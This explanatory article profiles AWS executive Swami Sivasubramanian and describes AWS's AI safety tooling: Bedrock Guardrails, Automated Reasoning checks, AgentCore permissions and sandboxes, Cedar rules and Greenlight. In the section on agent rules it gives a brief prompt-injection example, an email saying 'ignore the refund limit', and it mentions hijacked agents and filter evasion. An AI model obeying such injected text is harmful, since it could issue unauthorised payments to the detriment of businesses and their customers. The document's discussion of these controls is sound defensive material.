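# Swami Sivasubramanian: his AI work at Amazon Web Services and on the US National AI Advisory Committee

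## Who is Swami Sivasubramanian, and what has he been in charge of at AWS?

Swami Sivasubramanian is a computer scientist and a vice president of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. He led AWS's machine-learning services for several years and has led its work on AI agents since March 2025. From May 2022 to May 2025, he also sat on the committee that advises the US president on AI.

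Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet instead of buying and running them. AWS customers can rent AI in the same way, and much of it uses foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used as a base for many applications. An AI agent is software that uses such a model to plan and carry out steps, such as calling other programs, to reach a goal. For example, beyond telling a traveller about a cancelled flight as a chatbot can, an agent can book another one through the airline's systems.

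AWS is so large that its choices about these products affect many other companies. Its revenue was $30.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *AWS Hires Two Vice Presidents To Drive Agentic AI*, and it has millions of customers. Many of them will never train their own model, so the safety checks that AWS builds or leaves out partly determine how their AI behaves.

### From databases to machine learning

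Sivasubramanian joined Amazon in 2005 and worked first on databases. With eight others, he co-wrote the 2007 paper *Dynamo*, which described a storage system Amazon had built for tasks such as tracking shopping carts. Dynamo keeps copies of each item on several machines and accepts changes even when some of those machines can't be reached. The copies may then differ until the software reconciles them. This suits a shop because a deleted item occasionally reappearing in a cart does less harm than customers being unable to add new ones. In January 2012 AWS launched DynamoDB, a commercial database named after Dynamo and based partly on its ideas.

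In the same period, he and Allan Vermeulen, one of Amazon's earliest distinguished engineers, spent four months writing a replication engine, the component that keeps copies of data in sync. GeekWire reported after interviewing him in June 2026 that DynamoDB and the storage service S3 still depend on it.

His work on machine learning at AWS dates from about 2017, when the company launched Amazon SageMaker, its service for building, training and running machine-learning models. In 2023 it launched Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers use foundation models from several companies. Over those years he also took on databases and analytics, and by early 2025 his title was vice president of AI and data. In September 2023 he joined the S-team, the small group of senior leaders around Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

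It is harder to say how much of SageMaker and Bedrock is Sivasubramanian's own work. Amazon's official biography, *Swami Sivasubramanian, Vice President of Agentic AI, AWS*, calls him "the driving force" behind both and credits him with more than 250 patents and 40 scientific papers, but this is his employer's account. Other people also ran large parts of the business. CRN describes Vasi Philomin, who left AWS in 2025, as the vice president responsible for building and scaling its generative AI applications, including Bedrock. It seems fair to credit Sivasubramanian with leading the organisation that produced these services, but less safe to credit him with particular design decisions.

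### The reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

In early March 2025, AWS chief executive Matt Garman told staff by email that he was forming a new group for agentic AI. Sivasubramanian would lead it and report directly to Garman, who thought agents could become the company's "next multi-billion business", according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS forms new group focused on agentic AI*.

In a second email the same day, Peter DeSantis, then a senior vice president at AWS, moved Bedrock and SageMaker into the compute organisation, according to a fuller copy of the Reuters story in the Arizona Digital Free Press. eWeek's *Will Agentic AI Be the 'Next Multi-Billion Business for AWS?'* gives the same account. Sivasubramanian therefore took on what Garman saw as the next big market but gave up the two products for which he was best known.

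Those products went to Dave Brown, a long-serving AWS executive who ran the compute business. Business Insider's *A leaked AWS org chart shows who reports to CEO Matt Garman* lists Brown in 2026 as head of "Compute & ML Services" and includes both him and Sivasubramanian among Garman's 15 direct reports. Brown has since left. In messages to employees, Garman, Brown and Dave Treadwell, who had run the technology behind Amazon's shops, announced that Treadwell would take over the Compute and ML Services team on 1 August 2026. The messages don't mention Bedrock or SageMaker, but Treadwell probably now runs both, given the 2025 transfer and the team's name.

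Sivasubramanian's agent group was never in charge of Amazon's own foundation models. Rohit Prasad had led that work since 2023, in a team that Amazon calls its AGI (artificial general intelligence) organisation. In December 2025 Jassy announced Prasad's departure and put DeSantis in charge of the models, along with Amazon's custom chips and quantum computing. DeSantis would report to Jassy, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel would lead research on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*).

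Sivasubramanian's group grew again in May 2026, when he hired Shawn Bice, a security executive at Microsoft who had earlier run AWS's databases, to lead the Automated Reasoning Group. In automated reasoning, a computer uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements about a system or text. The group applies it to AI through neurosymbolic methods, which combine learned models with explicit logical rules. Sivasubramanian wrote that Bice "will report directly to me" in a memo quoted in CRN's *Microsoft VP Of Copilot Security And AI Joins AWS*. In the same memo, he put the group's scientists, developers and product managers under Bice and assigned the product managers to work automated reasoning into more of AWS's business.

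On 29 July 2026 he announced on LinkedIn that his organisation would become "Agentic AI & Emerging Technologies", with a new title for him to match. He described emerging technologies as work that "doesn't fit neatly into a team because it doesn't exist yet". According to GeekWire, he kept three products:

- Kiro, an AI coding tool.
- Amazon Quick, an assistant that searches and acts across a worker's email, calendar, documents and other applications.
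- AWS Transform, which uses agents to modernise old software.

He gained AWS Context, a service that turns a company's existing data into a knowledge graph (a map of things and how they relate) for agents to query. GeekWire also lists neurosymbolic AI among his new areas, but Bice had been reporting to him for more than two months by then, so that part of the change seems to have formalized a responsibility he already had.

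### Is he the head of AI at AWS?

People sometimes call Sivasubramanian the AI chief of AWS. The latest appointments on the public record give a more divided picture.

| Area | Who leads it | Place in the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiro, Amazon Quick, AWS Transform, AWS Context | Swami Sivasubramanian | AWS, under Garman |
| Automated reasoning, neurosymbolic AI | Shawn Bice | AWS, under Sivasubramanian |
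| AgentCore, the AWS platform for running, connecting and supervising agents | David Richardson, hired in 2025 | AWS; reporting line after July 2026 unclear |
| Bedrock and SageMaker | Dave Treadwell, since August 2026 | AWS, Compute and ML Services |
| Amazon's own foundation models and chips | Peter DeSantis, with Pieter Abbeel on frontier research | Amazon, under Jassy |

There is also a senior vice president for "AWS Applied AI Solutions", Colleen Aubrey, on Amazon's list of S-team members.

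"Head of AI agents at AWS" is more accurate, though the broader label has some basis. GeekWire wrote in July that his new role came with a larger mandate to shape AI strategy and technical direction across the whole cloud division. That influence doesn't give him control of every product, and the distinction affects who is responsible for each one. He led the organisation that launched Bedrock and its first safety tools, but Bedrock has been in another executive's organisation since March 2025.

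Sivasubramanian's work is even more clearly separate from Amazon's model-building. In the month his role expanded, Amazon laid off staff in its AGI organisation and confirmed that it was closing that organisation's San Francisco site. Business Insider reported that the company was winding down most of its Nova models. GeekWire noted that Sivasubramanian's organisation and the AGI organisation operate independently, so he was responsible for neither the cuts nor the models. Amazon still makes models. *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* (Hof, 2026) reports that in December 2026, at the annual AWS conference re:Invent, Amazon presented Ergo, a model with open weights, which others can download and run themselves.

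AgentCore is the hardest product to place, because it is unclear whether it still belongs to Sivasubramanian's organisation. Amazon's biography of him, which carries his title from before July, lists AgentCore among the products his team launched. AWS (2026) put new AgentCore features at the top of its announcements from the New York event where he gave the keynote that June. Richardson, who had spent 16 years at AWS before leaving for the payments company Stripe, was hired to run AgentCore day to day and is its last publicly named head. The Information likewise reported in 2026 that AWS had brought back a former executive from Stripe to oversee an agent effort, as part of a restructuring that was still under way in the product teams. In July, GeekWire's list of what Sivasubramanian would keep did not include AgentCore, but this is weak evidence that he lost it, since a news story's list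 can easily be incomplete.

Bice's position is better documented. According to Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, Bice was still vice president of AI services in December 2026 and was presenting AWS Greenlight, a new service that tries to prove that an agent stays within stated rules. No change to the arrangement in the May memo has been reported, so Greenlight very probably falls under Sivasubramanian.

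### How he runs the division

Amazon has a method for starting products called "working backwards", in which a team writes a press release and a list of questions and answers, usually six pages in all, and revises the document through layers of review before anyone builds anything. In 2025 Sivasubramanian noticed that coding tools had made a working demonstration quicker to produce than the document. For "a low-risk bet where we just want to prove our intuition", as he put it to GeekWire, he now tells teams to build the demonstration first and write the document later.

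He also keeps teams small. The division has dozens of them, many small enough to feed with two pizzas, which was Amazon's rule in its early days. Projects that once took 30 to 40 people now take six to eight, he says. Even when he is travelling, he watches for decisions waiting on him, because the teams move quickly and a delay of four or five days can add as much as 10% to a team's schedule.

The desktop version of Amazon Quick is the main example, and there are two accounts of how it began. According to GeekWire, Sivasubramanian and others saw in late January 2026 that the underlying models had become good enough, and he pulled together about six engineers. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, writes in All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* that a handful of scientists, frustrated by slow approvals, got together on their own, and one of them, Thomas Delteil,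 spent a night building the first prototype with Kiro. Sivasubramanian saw it within a week and gave it his full support, and engineers then joined. The two accounts are compatible, but in Vogels's, Sivasubramanian backed the idea rather than originating it.

Two hundred people inside Amazon were using the application after six weeks, and 10,000 were using it after ten. It went on sale on 28 April, about three months after the project started. By June, Vogels wrote, the small team had grown to several hundred people, and the problem had become how to let them keep working as a collection of small teams.

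Amazon reports large gains from this way of working, and all the figures are its own. One engineer built a notification feature for Kiro in a day and a half, when the estimate had been four weeks. Six engineers rebuilt Bedrock's inference engine, the software that runs the models when customers call them, in 76 days. The plan had been for 30 developers to take 12 to 18 months, so the work took roughly 15 person-months instead of 360 to 540. (GeekWire includes this among the stories from his division, although Bedrock had moved out of it a year earlier.) Both comparisons are with forecasts, and software forecasts are often wrong. In a June blog post, Sivasubramanian wrote that Amazon teams that reorganised their work around AI had a median productivity gain of 4.5 times, while teams that simply added AI tools to their old habits did not see the same results. The teams that chose to reorganise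 may well have differed from the others in skill or type of work, so the figure can't show how much of the gain came from reorganising.

Unable to sleep on a trip to India in early 2026, Sivasubramanian tried to rebuild the old replication engine with Kiro. He spent four nights correcting the agent step by step. On the fifth he realised that he had given it no way to test its own output. Once he had written a proper specification and set up the tests, the agent finished in about two hours. He never used the result, but he draws the same lesson for his teams, that the slow part is now "crafting the right specification and the tests". Amazon has started to move testing to when an agent writes the code, so that the agent can check its work before anything reaches customers.

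The division also tracks its AI spending as an operating cost, and even the heaviest users cost only a few thousand dollars a month. AI's effect on jobs is a sensitive subject at Amazon, which has cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025 and whose chief executive expects AI to shrink the corporate workforce over time. Sivasubramanian, however, says that in his own division the same number of people are taking on more work.

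## What are SageMaker and Bedrock, and how do their safety tools work?

A company uses SageMaker to build an AI model from its own data, and Bedrock to rent a model that someone else has built. SageMaker's safety tools therefore help a developer inspect a model, while Bedrock's check each message that goes into or comes out of a model.

### SageMaker and its tools for bias and explanation

AWS launched SageMaker in November 2017. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. Its data scientists load records of past loans into SageMaker, choose a learning method and train a model on rented machines. They test the model and put it online so the bank's other software can send it a loan application and get a prediction back. AWS supplies the machines and tools, and the bank decides what data to use and what counts as a good result.

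A model trained this way can copy unfairness in the old records. SageMaker Clarify, which AWS added in December 2020, measures some of it. Before training, Clarify compares the recorded outcomes for different groups. If the bank approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. After training, it compares the model's predictions in the same way, which shows whether the model has widened the gap.

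Clarify also estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed to a particular prediction. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Roughly, it adds income to different combinations of the other inputs, measures how much the prediction changes each time, and averages those changes.

The bank can't tell from any of this whether a gap is unjust. Fairness can be measured in several ways, and a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another. The bank has to choose which measure matters, and it can also choose not to run Clarify.

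### Bedrock and the models it offers

AWS previewed Bedrock in April 2023 and opened it to all customers that September. A customer's software sends text to a model through Bedrock and gets an answer back, and AWS charges the customer based on usage. AWS says it never shares these inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models, or uses them to train base models.

Bedrock had more than a hundred models by October 2026, according to an AWS executive whom Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, interviewed. The main developers are:

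- Anthropic, whose Claude models customers can now also run in their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).
- OpenAI, a recent arrival. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had been on Bedrock for less than six months and had grown faster there than any other provider's. They include Astra and, for eligible customers, GPT-6 Cyber.
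- Meta, Cohere and Amazon itself, which Mantel Group's *What's New in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails in 2026* lists alongside Anthropic.

Models from different developers refuse different requests, so a company that switches models may change how safely its product behaves. Bedrock Guardrails is meant to reduce that problem by applying the same checks to whichever model the company uses. It can also check models that run outside Bedrock, such as Google's Gemini.

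### One request through Bedrock Guardrails

AWS released Guardrails in April 2024, as BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024) reported, when Bedrock was still in Sivasubramanian's organisation. Imagine an online shop with a chatbot that runs on Bedrock. A customer writes that she bought a kettle 12 days ago, has the receipt and would like her money back. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens next:

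1. Bedrock runs her message through every input check that the shop has switched on, all at the same time. If one of them blocks the message, she sees a reply that the shop wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards anything the model has produced.
2. If the message passes, Bedrock takes the model's answer and runs the output checks on it.
3. If the answer passes too, it reaches her unchanged. If it fails, Bedrock either replaces it with the prepared reply or masks the sensitive part, such as someone's phone number, depending on the shop's settings.

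The shop can combine six kinds of check, which AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines as follows.

| Check | What it looks for | What the customer sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content filters | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, and "prompt attacks", which try to make a model ignore its instructions | How strict to be in each category |
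| Denied topics | Subjects the application should avoid, such as investment advice from a bank's chatbot | A short description of each topic |
| Word filters | Exact words or phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names | The list of words |
| Sensitive information filters | Personal data, such as addresses and dates of birth | Which data to look for, and whether to block or mask it |
| Contextual grounding checks | Answers that go beyond a source text or don't address the question | Whether to block or flag them |
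| Automated Reasoning checks | Answers that conflict with a set of logical rules | The rules |

Most of these checks rely on AI models that estimate what a text means, so they can miss harmful messages and block harmless ones. A stricter setting misses fewer harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones. In June 2025 AWS added a Standard tier for content filters and denied topics that handles misspellings better and supports up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). Guardrails doesn't check the separate reasoning that some models write before answering.

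### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Automated reasoning, a method older than today's chatbots, can prove that a statement holds for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries a program on only some inputs. AWS was already using it on security settings, for example to prove whether a customer's access rules would let the public read a private file. Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, apply this method to language models' answers.

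Logic can't work directly on ordinary English, so the shop first turns its returns policy into rules. Say the policy reads: "We give refunds only within 30 days of purchase and only with a receipt." The shop uploads it, and a language model picks out the variables and writes the rules. There might be three variables: the number of days since purchase, whether the customer has a receipt, and whether she is eligible for a refund. In SMT-LIB, the standard notation that AWS uses, the rules would look like this:

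```
(=> (and (<= daysSincePurchase 30) hasReceipt) refundEligible)
(=> (> daysSincePurchase 30) (not refundEligible))
(=> (not hasReceipt) (not refundEligible))
```

The arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". Under the top rule, anyone with a receipt who is within the 30 days gets a refund, and under the other two, everyone else is refused. Someone at the shop should review these rules, because small differences in wording matter. Without the word "only", the policy wouldn't cover a return on day 31, and the last two rules might be missing.

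When the chatbot tells the customer that she can have a refund, language models translate the exchange into the same variables. The premises (12 days, receipt) come from her message, and the claim (eligible) comes from the chatbot's answer. A program called an SMT solver then looks for a situation in which the rules and premises are true but the claim is false. It finds none, which proves the claim. The solver can also look for a situation in which the rules, premises and claim are all true, and the results of the two searches distinguish the main verdicts.

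| Customer's message | Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought 12 days ago, has the receipt | You can have a refund | Valid | The claim must be true |
| Bought 45 days ago, has the receipt | You can have a refund | Invalid | The claim must be false |
| Bought 12 days ago, doesn't mention a receipt | You can have a refund | Satisfiable | True with a receipt, false without one |
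| Bought 45 days ago, which is within the 30 days | You can have a refund | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |
| Bought "about a month ago", has the receipt | You can have a refund | Translation ambiguous | The language models disagree about the number of days |
| Asks when the shop opens | At nine | No translations | The rules have no variable for opening hours |

The system also returns a "too complex" verdict for text that exceeds its limits. If an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict becomes the overall result.

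This check returns a verdict, with the relevant rules or an example, but unlike the other checks, it never blocks anything. The shop's own software determines what happens next. After a verdict of "satisfiable", for instance, the chatbot could ask whether the customer has her receipt, or add that condition to its answer.

The solver is most useful when several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* gives the example of a park with a $50 entry fee. A senior wants to visit in the low season with $35.40, and a chatbot tells him it isn't enough. With the ordinary senior discount, he would need $35.75. But if he first buys $15 of park credit for $9, he gets a smaller discount and pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this option, while two Claude models from 2025 wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

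### What the proof leaves out

The mathematical guarantee covers only the last step. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models do the translation and can make mistakes. To reduce this risk, several models translate the same text independently, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. Customers can lower the score they require, which produces more verdicts but also more mistakes.

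The rules may also omit something important. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid". The system will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, but the application has to check for that warning.

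The checks work only in US English and can't start until the answer is complete. They take 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to An and colleagues, which is a long wait in a live chat.

### What does "up to 99% accuracy" mean?

AWS advertises that these checks identify correct answers with "up to 99% accuracy". It used the figure in its 2025 launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, and again when it extended the checks to Sydney in June 2026. The launch post doesn't describe a test that produced the figure.

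The best available evidence is the paper by An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, though Sivasubramanian is not an author. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. In 377 the answer was correct, and most of the other 186 came from altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the automatically written rules beforehand.

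The paper's main result is 99.4% "soundness", which it defines as one minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approve an answer. The system wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 answers. A system that never approved anything would score 100% for soundness, so the paper also reports the share of correct answers approved, which was only 14.9%. The system's accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

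They compared their system with others, including language models that simply read the policy and judged the answer.

| Method | Soundness | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that agree | 99.4% | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
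| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 98.2% | 30 | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 49 | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for consistency between answers | 93.0% | 118 | 86.3% | 10.8% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an approved answer. About one in 18 of the AWS system's approvals was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for the single language model, which approved nearly four times as many correct answers. The AWS system made only 10 wrong approvals, so that difference could be due to chance. Much of the system's high soundness therefore seems to come from approving very few answers.

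That caution can still be worthwhile. A bank may prefer to send most answers to staff if this prevents a few expensive mistakes, and it also gets a record of which rules support each approval. But it is misleading to say that the system "identifies correct answers with up to 99% accuracy" when it recognised about 15% of correct answers in its makers' own test.

Human review of the rules seems to help. In a test of 62 cases on Ryanair's refund policy, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5% after a person spent several hours making corrections, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the system should have rejected only 18 of the answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. The person making the corrections could also run some of the tests along the way, and only about a third were held back.

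Feeding the verdicts back to the chatbot helps too. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers the system judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of rewriting. Because the same system gave the feedback and judged the results, this shows that more answers passed its checks, which may not quite mean that more were correct.

### How well do the other filters work?

AWS advertises on its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* product page that the filters block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. The page doesn't identify the test material or give the rate of false alarms, which matters because a filter can block more harmful content by blocking more of everything. AWS has also described the same 88% as "accuracy", which is a different measure.

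Independent tests give very different results. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters on more than 100,000 examples based on real safety policies. Bedrock's filter caught 80% of the unsafe examples about cybersecurity and 53% in finance, but only 33% in law and 27% of those based on the EU's AI Act. It did much better than Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which caught less than 14% in every area. But Granite Guardian, a small open model from IBM, beat Bedrock in every area, catching between 55% and 90%. *POLY-GUARD* found that missed harms were a bigger problem than false alarms across the filters. Two of the paper's authors work for Virtue AI, an AI security company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

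Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, an undated test by a consultancy, is far more favourable. Wavestone tested the filters on their default settings, using prompts of which a third were malicious. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's filters all scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Amazon's Bedrock filter caught the most malicious prompts, while Microsoft's never blocked a legitimate one. In a second test, all three blocked between 95% and 97% of automated attacks. Raising Bedrock's sensitivity caught more attacks but blocked more harmless prompts.

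Differences in test material probably explain much of the disagreement, since Microsoft's filter also did well in one comparison and very badly in the other. Wavestone used familiar kinds of attack, whereas many *POLY-GUARD* examples break specialised rules, such as those on data protection, that don't match any of Bedrock's built-in categories. A bank should therefore expect a standard filter to catch common abuse much more reliably than breaches of financial rules. AWS has updated its filters since 2025, so the rates may have changed.

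People who try to evade such filters can sometimes succeed. Kang and colleagues confirmed this for five of the strongest filters in their comparison, but Bedrock's was not among those five.

### Who is responsible for the settings?

The main objection to this system is that it leaves so much to the customer. A company must create a guardrail and apply it to its requests before the guardrail does anything. A small firm may switch on only a few checks and never measure what gets through. The people harmed by a bad answer are often the firm's users, who have no say in the settings.

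AWS applies to AI a principle it calls shared responsibility, which it first developed for security. For security, AWS protects the buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer protects what it puts on them, for example by deciding who can open a file. For AI, AWS provides the checks and keeps them running, while the customer chooses which to use and tests whether they are good enough for its purpose.

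AWS also publishes AI Service Cards, which it introduced in November 2022. Each card describes an AWS service or model, including its intended uses, its limitations and how to deploy it. The first three covered face matching, reading identity documents and transcribing speech. The cards are AWS's descriptions of its own products, not independent audits. For a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, customers need the developer's own documents.

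The division makes sense for some decisions, because only the shop knows its refund policy and only a bank can say what its chatbot should never discuss. It makes less sense for the filters, because AWS chooses the models behind them and is best placed to measure their errors. AWS could publish detection and false-alarm rates for each category and setting, which would give customers a much better basis for choosing than a single "up to" figure. AWS also updates the models automatically, which can change how a shop's guardrail behaves even if the shop has changed nothing, and it advises customers to keep testing.

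## How does AWS try to keep AI agents within bounds?

AWS checks the actions an AI agent takes as well as the text it handles. A shop can decline to pay a refund that its chatbot wrongly promised, but an agent with access to the payment system may send the money before anyone reads its message. Text filters such as Bedrock Guardrails can't do much about this, because a harmful action may look harmless as text. For example, a request to cancel booking 4471 contains nothing offensive or private, and whether it is a mistake depends on whose booking it is and what the agent did a moment earlier.

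### What Sivasubramanian has said about trusting agents

In his keynote at re:Invent in December 2025, Sivasubramanian described agents that take a goal in ordinary language, write their own plan and code, call the tools they need and complete the task. This makes them useful, but it also means nobody reviews the steps in advance.

He has backed mathematical logic as part of the remedy. In a LinkedIn post, he called Automated Reasoning checks "a new milestone in AI safety", according to a press article republished by the software company Kognitos. The article credits the product to his colleague Byron Cook, an AWS scientist. The praise seems generous, because the checks approved few of the correct answers in the test by An and colleagues. But his May 2026 memo shows that he has since assigned staff to work on the idea.

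By December 2026, Sivasubramanian was also urging companies to change faster. *In an era of times of great change* (Moore, 2026) quotes him criticizing people who stick to old methods while expecting better results.

AWS chief executive Matt Garman explained at that month's re:Invent why he thinks adoption depends on trust. Customers tell him that they hold agents back because they can't confidently let them work alone. Small errors also add up over a long job. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, he said, it has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, as Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reported. (The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%.)

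This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. Agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, so the real figure could be much better. The calculation is also a better argument for more accurate agents than for stricter controls, because blocking a forbidden action prevents harm but leaves the job unfinished, and controls don't stop errors that break no rule.

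### Identity, permissions and isolation

AgentCore supplies the basic controls. Suppose an airline uses it for an agent that rebooks passengers on other flights. AgentCore gives the agent an identity separate from that of the employee who set it up, and stores the credentials it needs. The agent can act under that identity or with limited access that a passenger has granted. The booking system can then reject its requests for anyone else's booking, and the airline can trace each action to the agent that took it.

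The next control is isolation, which the AWS engineer Brooker (2026) describes as putting the agent in a box. Each session gets its own isolated space, where the agent can run the code it writes and store what it needs to remember. The only way out of the box is AgentCore Gateway, which connects the agent to outside tools. If a malicious web page takes control of one passenger's agent, that agent shouldn't be able to read another passenger's session. AWS also offers Strands Box, which according to Faye runs agents inside very small virtual machines.

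Isolation doesn't make the agent's permitted actions safe. An agent that is allowed to cancel bookings can still cancel the wrong one, so the airline also needs rules about which of the agent's requests to allow.

### Rules that the agent can't argue with

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into its instructions, such as "Never refund more than $500." But the model processes that rule as text, like the rest of its input, and an attacker can add more text. In a prompt injection, a customer's email might contain the words "ignore the refund limit". AWS writes on its security blog that language models "are probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms", and advises companies to place fixed controls outside the agent rather than rely on prompts or the model's own training.

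In AgentCore, customers can write such controls in Cedar, a language that AWS designed for deciding who may do what. A simplified Cedar rule for refunds might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

The "principal" is whoever is making the request, and the "resource" is what the request concerns. This rule restricts neither, so anyone may issue a refund of up to $500. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so a refund of $501 fails unless another rule allows it. A customer can also write "forbid" rules, which override any permission.

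According to AWS, when an agent tries to use a tool, AgentCore intercepts the request at the gateway and checks it against the rules before the tool runs. If someone has tricked the agent into requesting a $5,000 refund, the result of the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the trick was.

If a rule applies only to individual requests, an agent could still issue ten refunds of $500, so AWS has added rules about sequences of actions. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes how a company can require steps to happen in a set order, or require a recorded human approval before an important action. Permissions can also narrow automatically when a person stops paying attention. AWS has released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing such rules. A company could use it to cap an agent's total spending or restrict what the agent does after opening sensitive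 data.

### What AWS Greenlight adds

Somebody still has to write the rules, and a large company may need thousands. Two rules may conflict, or they may be harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, if one rule lets an agent read customer records and another lets it send email outside the company, the agent could leak those records.

AWS released Greenlight in preview on 1 December 2026 to help keep AI agents within bounds. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the clearest account of how it works. Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to every tool and network destination, and the company decides which connections to open. The company picks source material, such as procedures, security standards and records of the agent's past actions, and a language model drafts rules from it. Automated reasoning checks for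 conflicts between the rules and for any path to something the agent shouldn't reach. Before staff approve a change, they can see which past actions it would have blocked. Greenlight then sends the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box, which checks every tool call against them.

This is an example of neurosymbolic AI. In *prove it part 2*, an AWS guide for startups, the language model handles the conversation and the logic handles correctness. The older Automated Reasoning checks work in the same way, but they have to translate each chatbot answer from English into logic, and much can go wrong in that translation. Greenlight has an important advantage because a tool call is already structured, with a name, fields and values. It needs a language model mainly to draft the rules, which people can review before they take effect. The low approval rate that An and colleagues found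 is therefore probably weak evidence of how Greenlight will perform.

In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says Greenlight is new in examining rules before they reach the agent. It searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and it looks for permissions that become dangerous together. Dickson points out that other tools already enforced rules outside the agent. AgentCore did so with Cedar, and Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for this in April 2026.

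### The airline example

Shawn Bice, who leads automated reasoning under Sivasubramanian, gives the example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day. An agent with a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers daily. Greenlight suggested a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it holds, according to Faye.

A flight-booking agent can illustrate how such a proof could work. A traveller whose flight is badly delayed wants an earlier one. The agent finds a free seat and cancels the old booking, but someone else takes the new seat before the agent can book it, leaving the traveller without a seat. Testers could easily miss this because the same steps succeed whenever nobody else takes the seat first.

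"Stranded" is too vague for a computer, so the airline needs something more exact. Let *s* be the number of confirmed seats that the traveller holds, and suppose the rule is that the agent may cancel a seat only when *s* is at least 2. The proof is then short:

- At the start, *s* is 1.
- A successful booking raises *s* by 1, and a failed one leaves it unchanged.
- A cancellation lowers *s* by 1, but the gateway allows it only when *s* is at least 2, so at least one seat remains.

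No sequence of these actions, however long, can bring *s* down to 0. If the airline left out the rule, an automated search would find the bad sequence, in which the agent cancels first and then fails to book.

Testing can't practically give the same assurance. If the airline ran 1,000 test rebookings without a failure, it could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 0.3%, which could still mean 300 stranded travellers a day. To lower that limit to one a day, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, all resembling real conditions.

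### What does the proof leave out?

In the example, the proof depends on *s* being right. If the booking tool reports a seat as confirmed when it isn't, the agent can cancel the traveller's only real seat without breaking the rule. Dickson notes that Greenlight's analysis assumes tools correctly report what they have done, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". He also found smaller pitfalls in AWS's documentation. For instance, a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and some checks end without a conclusion.

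The proof also covers only the routes the company has asked about. According to CBINEWS, AWS warns in its documentation that its access check applies to a particular gateway and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another one. If the airline's agent has a second way into the booking system, the rule about cancellations doesn't apply there.

Logic can show that a set of rules is consistent, but not that it is what the company needs. Many policies are known only to long-serving staff, or are exceptions that nobody wrote down. According to Mzekandaba, AWS says Greenlight can infer unwritten rules from an agent's past behaviour. This could help, but past behaviour includes mistakes, and a busy reviewer may approve a rule that makes one of them permanent.

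A poor decision may also break no rule. The agent could move a traveller to a 30-hour journey with two connections when a direct flight has seats, and *s* would never fall below 1. The airline could add a rule about journey times, but it can't write one for every kind of bad judgement. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst whom CBINEWS quotes, similarly says that a person has to interpret instructions such as using good judgement with upset customers.

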